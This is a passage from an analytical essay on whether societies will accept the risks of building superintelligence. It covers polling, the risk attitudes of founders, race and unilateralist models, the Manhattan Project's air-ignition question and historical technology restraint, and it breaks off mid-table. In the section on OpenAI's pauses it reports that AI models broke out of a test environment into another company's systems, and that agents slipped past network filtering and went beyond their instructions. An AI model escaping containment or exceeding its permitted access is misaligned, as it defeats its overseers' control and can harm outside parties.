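But "don't care" is too strong. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay rent may put the cost of living first while still wanting strict limits on AI. When Schubert and colleagues asked about extinction directly, their American participants tended to think reducing the risk deserved funding more than other areas of government, such as education and health care. People seem to give extinction a high priority when someone raises the subject but otherwise forget about it.

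Other surveys also found that the public gives AI low priority. AI came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation, even though half of the voters thought it was moving too fast. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States and four European countries. Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

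Trippenbach and colleagues also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective, and those about human extinction came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast AI could improve and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test doesn't establish them. People may also have doubted that extinction was likely, or felt they could do nothing about it. None of these reactions means that they would accept the risk.

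The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated extinction among the strongest reasons not to develop advanced AI, along with human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Both results can be true, because people may agree with an argument that doesn't move them to act. But both teams also have a strategy to defend. The institute campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, while Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign groups, want campaigners to emphasise everyday harms.

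Voters who want restraint also need a candidate who supports it. In the September poll that Labow describes, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party could do a good job. A voter who would refuse even a 1% risk may find that both candidates have similar AI policies, and choose between them on taxes or immigration instead.

The public's reluctance to gamble therefore does less to prevent the gamble than polls on bans might suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research showing that elites and institutions have more influence over policy when the public considers an issue unimportant. A few determined companies could then have more influence than a large majority that mildly disagrees with them. Public priorities can change quickly, however. Jain compares AI to abortion in the United States, where polls didn't reveal how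 much the end of the constitutional right would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters. An AI disaster that people survived might lead them to vote for caution, but they couldn't change policy after one that caused extinction.

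## The risk tolerance of those who build AI, and the pressure of competition

The fourth premise is that those willing to gamble on superintelligence are in a position to decide for everyone, including people who would refuse. A few companies now decide how quickly to build more powerful AI, within whatever limits governments set. The premise could be true because the people who run these companies are unusually bold, or because they are ordinary people in a situation that pushes them to go ahead.

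### Bold or merely confident

Company founders have a reputation for loving risk. In *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019) tested whether this was true among 999 people who worked at four sites of CIC, an American company that rents offices to start-ups. People rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and with money. As a reward for taking part, they could choose either a $5 gift card or a lottery entry, worth $2 on average, for a chance to win a $2,000 gift card.

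Depending on the measure, founders were 22 to 41% more risk-tolerant than ordinary employees. Leaders who hadn't founded a company were 13 to 24% more tolerant, and employees with patents 5 to 16%. The groups ranked in the same order on all three measures, even though lotteries and questionnaires usually agree poorly.

But the lottery offered about a one in 1,000 chance of winning, and most people like long shots when they have little to lose. Even among those who gave themselves middling or low scores for risk-taking, 59% chose the lottery. The choice is weak evidence of how a founder would treat a 10% chance of losing everything. Founders may also describe themselves as bold because people expect it of them, and starting a company may make a person bolder. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

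Founders also had more faith than employees in their own ability to get things done. A confident person who doesn't like risk can still take a gamble that looks reckless to others, because they think their own odds are better. In Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% thought a typical business like theirs had such good odds.

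In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo distinguished overconfidence from a taste for risk by letting people choose whether to enter contests in which either chance or skill decided who made money. Someone who just enjoys gambling should enter both kinds, but more people entered when skill mattered, apparently because they overestimated how they would rank against the others.

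Later experiments complicate this. Don Moore and Daylian Cain found that too many people enter contests that seem easy, while too few enter difficult ones. People overrate their own performance at hard tasks, but they overrate other people's even more. Making superintelligence safe is presumably hard, so developers might overestimate their chance of success without thinking they are better than their rivals. Grieco and Hogarth reject overconfidence as the explanation. They argue, with support from an experiment, that people like gambles with unknown odds when they feel competent in the subject. AI developers are experts facing unknown odds, so this account may fit them best.

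No study seems to have measured the risk attitudes of AI developers as a group. The Microsoft programmers whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed used AI tools, which is different from building the most advanced models. We also cannot infer much about a company's staff from its founder, since Kerr and colleagues found little correlation between the personalities of leaders and their employees.

If AI developers are mainly confident, good evidence of danger could change their plans, as Knight Lee's view of the enthusiasts implies. But a leader who trusts their own company's skill may accept that AI is dangerous in general and still expect their own project to be the exception.

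### What the heads of AI companies say

Several heads of AI companies have said openly that the technology could end in catastrophe. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that AI would most likely be great but had perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of going bad. In interviews in 2023 and 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going very badly wrong at between 10 and 25%. "Going bad" could include disasters that most people survive, so these aren't all estimates of extinction risk.

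In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) describes powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei finds it deeply unclear whether society is mature enough for such power, but believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and that "We need to slow down."

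The same month, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a senior researcher at the company gave this estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that the estimate covered the next ten years and that the departing employee accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If worried people tend to resign, those who stay will be more willing to accept the risk on average, even if nobody changes their mind. One resignation doesn't show how common such departures are.

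These speakers all say how large they think the risk is, but none says how much risk they would accept. A person can believe the risk is 20% and keep building without finding that acceptable. Suppose a company's head thinks that rivals will build superintelligence regardless, with a 20% risk of extinction, and that a careful company in the lead could reduce this to 15%. Joining the race then looks like the safest choice available. Amodei's word "inevitable" suggests this kind of reasoning.

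The reasoning assumes that rivals would go ahead at the same speed anyway. If another well-funded company makes everyone hurry, joining the race could instead raise the risk from 20% to 25%. The head of a company will find it hard to judge this impartially, because one answer justifies the company's existence and the other suggests closing it. The call to slow down at least implies that Amodei thinks the pace can change, even if the arrival of powerful AI can't be prevented.

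### One willing builder in ten

The boldest or most optimistic developer matters more than the average one if any of them can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each of N independent actors goes ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

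1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89%.

| Number of actors | Each has a 5% chance of going ahead | Each has a 20% chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

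In Bostrom and colleagues' model, someone may take a harmful step even though everyone wants what is best for all and acts only if they think the step would do more good than harm. Each person's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

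The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues think that well-meaning developers should likewise ask what it would mean if they were the only ones who wanted to go ahead. In an example where good and bad initiatives are equally common and estimates are noisy, someone deciding alone could go ahead if they estimated the value at anything above zero, but each of two actors should do so only above 0.54, and each of four only above 1.

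The 89% figure depends on the ten actors judging independently. AI developers read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all ten reached the same decision, the chance that any went ahead would be only 20%. But developers also watch each other, which makes the problem worse, because one that would have waited may go ahead after a rival does.

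The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without society's approval often do good, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support conformity. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it carries less weight when the gamble risks extinction, because societies can learn from a lone inventor's mistake only if they survive it.

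If building superintelligence instead required all ten actors to agree, and each had an 80% chance of agreeing, the project would go ahead only 11% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example of such a power to block. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has a veto, such as a government that controls the supply of advanced chips.

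### Rushing without a taste for risk

Competition can lead people to gamble even when they agree about the danger and would rather not. Suppose a developer values winning the race safely at 1 and extinction at 0. If it rushes, it wins, but with a 20% risk of extinction. If it holds back, a more careful rival wins, with a 10% risk of extinction.

Rushing is worth 0.8 × 1, or 0.80. The value of holding back depends on how much the developer values a world in which the rival wins. If that world is worth 0.5, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the developer rushes. If it is worth 0.95, holding back is worth 0.855, and the developer lets the rival win. The two choices are equal when that world is worth about 0.89.

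Even a developer near the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable risk aversion would rush if losing were worth less than about 0.74. Distrust of the rival matters more than caution. If the developer believes the rival would run a 30% risk, holding back is worth at most 0.70, so the developer rushes even if it has no preference about who wins.

The rival faces the same choice. Suppose a developer who rushes always beats one who doesn't, and that each has an even chance of winning if both rush or neither does. The table shows the value of each combination of choices to the first developer.

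| Choices | Losing is worth 0.5 | Losing is worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.675 | 0.878 |
| Only the first rushes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Both rush | 0.60 | 0.78 |

When losing is worth 0.5, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 0.60 each, although they would each get 0.675 if both were careful. When losing is worth 0.95, each prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful, but to rush if it expects the other to rush. Two developers who hardly mind losing can therefore race if they don't trust each other, and a reliable way to check each other's precautions could be enough to stop them.

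*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this reasoning to any number of teams. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Losing to a team that succeeds is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. The two developers above had enmities of 0.5 and 0.05.

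Consider the case where nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs ε / n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

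or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. The next table sets μ to 1, so that a team with no ability at all could draw level with the ablest by dropping every precaution. It gives the risk of disaster that follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
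|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race to build AI becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' abilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing about these abilities can't react this way. AI companies publish test results for their models, so they know a good deal about how they compare with each other.

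The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that safety work only slows a team down. In practice, some safety work also makes AI more useful, which weakens the incentive to skip it. When ability matters much more than cutting corners, the risk in the model falls towards zero.

Enmity is the most questionable input. If superintelligence would bring utopia to everyone regardless of who built it, losing should be worth almost as much as winning, and developers would have little reason to race. The pressure to race comes from believing that the winner will keep most of the wealth or power, or will use it badly. That belief is hard to reconcile with the 90/10 vote, in which everyone shares in the utopia. A company head who promises abundance for all and also insists on winning must think the promise depends on who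 wins.

### The fear of falling behind

People often claim that leaders take more risks when they believe they are losing ground. Prospect theory gives one reason, since someone who sees standing still as a loss may gamble to avoid it. *Racing to the Precipice* gives another that doesn't involve risk attitudes. In its model, weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own ability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with an ability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while one with an ability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so the danger of its own AI rarely matters to it, while reducing safety improves its chance of winning.

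The evidence from international relations is weak. Political scientists can't run experiments on governments, so they mostly interpret past crises. A standard example is Jimmy Carter's failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages from Iran, which he ordered after months of humiliation. But a historian who already knows that a leader gambled can easily conclude that the leader must have felt they were losing. Carter may instead have overestimated the mission's chance of success. A proper test would establish how leaders saw their position before they acted, and would include leaders who felt they were falling behind but did nothing.

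The early history of the atomic bomb shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormously powerful chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat at first vowed to tell no one, but spoke to colleagues after war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. This set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, and left after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

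Rotblat's attitude to risk needn't have changed. The war made silence look more dangerous than speaking, much as a careless rival makes holding back look more dangerous than rushing. Fear of a competitor can therefore lead people to take risks even if the psychology of losses plays no part.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project is also the best-known case of a few insiders judging a risk to everyone. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

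Hans Bethe, an expert on nuclear fusion, checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos. The reaction can spread only if burning air gains energy faster than it loses it, and hot air loses a lot of energy as radiation, which escapes because the atmosphere is transparent to it. Konopinski, Edward Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses always exceeded the gains, even under assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger.

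They wrote this up only in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. The report called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to estimate it from the size of the nuclei. Researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s, without being told what they were for. Fusion turned out to be even less likely than the report had assumed.

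Shortly before Trinity, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, reports that General Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, was annoyed at first but later thought the joke had calmed people's nerves. The test also had a deadline, because a delay would have left President Truman starting talks with Stalin at Potsdam without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb.

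Soon after the war, Time reported that Bethe had told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that atomic bombs were extremely unlikely to ignite the air or the sea. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in a magazine. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton also told Buck that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

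There is good reason to doubt the number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which to calculate one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Bethe had already rejected it in the 1970s, writing that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. In a 1991 interview that appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Horgan's own note misreads Buck's article and gives the odds as one in three million.

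Bethe also believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks it more likely that Compton did say something of the kind, because Compton never corrected the article. Three in a million was almost certainly not calculated, but it may well have been the risk Compton considered acceptable. That would make him one of the few insiders who ever gave a figure for acceptable risk.

The risks that heads of AI companies describe are enormous by that standard, since 10% is about 33,000 times as high. Compton's threshold was also much stricter than counting deaths would require. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War killed on an average day. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths could have accepted a much higher risk to end the war sooner. Compton apparently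 thought the end of humanity would be far worse than the sum of the deaths.

The physicists' willingness to take risks hardly mattered, because they could calculate a clear answer. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence. When insiders can't show that a disaster is impossible, the decision depends on how much risk they find acceptable, and scientists can be careless about this. Kent's main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared could create a form of matter that would consume the earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss the danger. But Busza and colleagues, who reviewed it, also used the Moon's survival to argue that the risk was below about one in 10,000 on cautious assumptions. They at first called this a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

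Kent calculated that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk of such a catastrophe would have to be below about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations were ignored. Few technologies could meet that standard, and people may reasonably accept more risk for a cure for ageing than for a physics experiment. Kent's other proposal is easier to apply to AI. He argued that society should agree on an acceptable risk before the project starts, and that experts with no stake in the project should help judge whether it meets the limit.

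## Whether societies hold back from technologies they could build

Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before a dangerous project starts. The argument from readiness to gamble implies that this won't happen with advanced AI, because restraint is unlikely. But restraint comes in degrees. Developers can delay a technology temporarily, and governments can allow its development but limit its use. The strictest form is a ban on development. Brief delays in the past are weak evidence that a ban could last, so it matters which kind of restraint each historical case involved.

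In the essay on slowing down AI, Grace lists about ten areas where worries about safety or ethics seem to have greatly slowed research or uptake. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In the most serious example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

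Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes a similar case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. They also gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. The true number may be higher, because people forget weapons that states never built and may decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

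### How much the lists prove

Grace and Maas chose cases in which something held a technology back, so we can't use their lists to estimate how often that happens. To estimate it, someone would have to list promising but dangerous technologies before knowing whether they were built, and then count how many were. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, has the same limitation, because many of its cases came from searching an incident database for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped".

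Some of the cases also have little to do with caution. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. By Maas's own account, only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, a country's reputation or public pressure.

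A more serious objection is that many of the abandoned technologies offered little profit or military advantage, so the people deciding whether to develop them had little reason to go ahead. No army needed Teller's enormous bomb, and long-range missiles could do the job of a nuclear-powered bomber more cheaply. The strep A vaccine might have saved millions of lives, but most of the people who die of strep A live in poor countries, so neither American regulators nor drug companies had much to gain from hurrying.

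### Five technologies compared

The following cases differ in how much people gave up, who was in danger and how easily others could catch someone who broke the rules.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | Who bore the risk | Ease of detecting a breach | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but a short delay cost little | Laboratory staff, then the public | Fairly easy once scientists published | About seven months, followed by safety rules |
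| Heritable gene editing | Small for most families | The child and its descendants | Hard before a birth | Decades, with one known offender |
| Human cloning | Small | The child and the woman carrying it | Hard before a birth | About 30 years so far |
| Civil nuclear power | Large | People near the plant, and sometimes far away | Very easy | Decades in some countries, not at all in others |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a state with powerful enemies | Everyone | Easy for tests, harder for secret programmes | No general ban on development, but no use in war since 1945 |

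In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held off after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody seems to have broken this moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger.

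The scientists gave up very little, since the delay was short and applied to their rivals too. They were also among the first people an accident would have harmed, and many feared that if they did nothing, politicians would impose stricter rules. The later safety rules came under more strain. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had approved it. The breach became public within months, and nobody was hurt.

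Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. Dozens of countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with such an embryo. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls with a gene edited to protect them from HIV. Almost nobody had known about the pregnancy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist is known to have followed. The ban survived because his breach endangered only a few children, but a single breach might be enough to end a ban on superintelligence.

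Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by testing embryos, so most of them lose little from the ban on editing. Even fewer people want a cloned child. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 after 277 attempts, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, and the high failure rate would deter many scientists anyway.

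Nuclear power offered much more. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected switching on a reactor already built at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. The referendum is one of the closest real counterparts to the imaginary vote on superintelligence, though some people were probably voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

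American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania hardened opposition, but utilities had already cancelled many orders because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Countries that turned away from nuclear power could still generate electricity by burning coal or gas.

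Nuclear weapons are the main case against optimism about restraint. The United States built them out of fear that Germany would do so first, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years after Hiroshima. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control dangerous nuclear work and the United States would later give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly see the plan's failure as a warning. One of them, Boudreaux, argues that rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

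Later efforts to limit the spread of the bomb were more successful. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Many other countries relied on an ally's protection, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours were holding back too. Restraint failed between the superpowers, where the rivalry was strongest, but was much more common among states that could get security in another way.

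### Risk attitudes or circumstances

A country's general attitude to risk can't easily explain these differences. The same American public lived with thousands of nuclear weapons and opposed human cloning. France and Germany chose opposite policies on nuclear power, although the Global Preference Survey found only modest differences in risk attitudes between countries. People's feelings about a particular technology explain the differences somewhat better, since dread helped turn voters against nuclear power. But dread didn't stop the superpowers from building nuclear weapons, which people surely dread at least as much.

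The size of the gain, who receives it and what rivals are doing explain more than risk attitudes do. Restraint lasted when few people wanted the technology or when they had a substitute. When a state believed that its survival depended on the technology, it went ahead. The ease of detecting a breach seems to matter mainly when the temptation is strong. Cloning a baby in secret might be possible, but hardly anyone wants to. Soviet leaders did think biological weapons were worth having. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against them in 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Five hand-picked cases can't prove this explanation, but they fit it better than they fit one based on risk attitudes.

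AI lacks some of the conditions that made restraint easier in the past. Maas concedes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. But AI companies sell each new model, and several of them compete. Of these conditions, only public dislike may have changed since Maas wrote in 2022, as most Americans now think AI is developing too fast.

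AI also differs from nuclear weapons in a way that could favour restraint. A bomb can protect the country that owns it, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owners along with everyone else. A government that was sure of this outcome would have no reason to build one, even if its rivals were trying, but it might still be tempted if it put the risk at 10%. Leaders' estimates of the risk therefore matter more for AI than they did for the bomb.

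### OpenAI's two pauses

So far, AI companies have mostly practised the mildest form of restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

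OpenAI paused training a second time after a smaller escape on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, an AI agent exploited a gap in network filtering to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has since barred internet access during its most advanced training.

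OpenAI paused twice even though no law required it and its rivals kept working, so competition doesn't rule out every kind of restraint. But both pauses were short, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout the second. OpenAI was also responding to visible failures of its own systems, and it is much easier to stop after an embarrassing break-in than in anticipation of a catastrophe.

Other companies did not automatically follow OpenAI's pause. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping. Both were also heading for stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes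 on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

OpenAI's leaders now support limits in principle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build it than surrender human control. But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their promise does not require them to give anything up until someone decides that the next model would go too far, and without outside rules OpenAI itself would make that decision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* does ask for government action to "shift incentives"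 and help companies coordinate.

Even a short delay can be useful if people learn from it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a developer who learns about an irreversible technology both by advancing it and by waiting. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. The paper nevertheless judges that a 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a lot and caused no significant harm. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens the judgment that nothing had gone seriously wrong, though it doesn't prove that the letter was right.

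### Bills and presidential statements

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that do. It also calls for international agreements to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

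The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Some existing models might qualify. Such a broad definition makes the ban harder to evade, but it also gives everyone who sells or relies on current AI a reason to oppose it.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. As a narrower first step, Casar now wants the next Congress to give priority to banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, 2026). This may attract less opposition because it would leave most current products alone. It could be harder to enforce,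 though, because AI already helps with ordinary programming at the companies that build it, and inspectors would have to decide when that help becomes self-improvement.

President Donald Trump's statements about AI have shifted. In mid-September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month, Condon reports, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October, Trump announced a task force on AI, which the Washington Examiner described in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

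In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

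Trump's statements about the danger of AI have changed more than his statements about competition. He expressed a wish to stay ahead of China both when he refused to slow down in September and when he commented on guardrails in November. If that wish is the main obstacle to regulation, persuading him that AI is dangerous may not be enough. A deal that also slowed China would directly address his concern about losing the lead.

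### How a treaty could change the race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted such a deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

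The draft treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. Some models that existed in 2025 had used four or five times the upper limit, so the treaty would stop companies from training at a scale they had already reached, though people could keep using existing AI.

Coalition members would track AI chips from the factory onwards and allow inspectors to see how owners use them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, since these could make small training runs dangerous. The research ban looks harder to enforce, because the equipment needed is less conspicuous than a large data centre.

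A simple game from Grace helps explain what the treaty is for. Two countries each have 10 units of wealth, and building a superintelligence costs 1. If either country builds one, there is some chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one country built it, that country takes the other's 10 units. Grace uses a 50% risk, and the table adds the results for 10%.

| Who builds | Our payoff at a 50% risk | Our payoff at a 10% risk |
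|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
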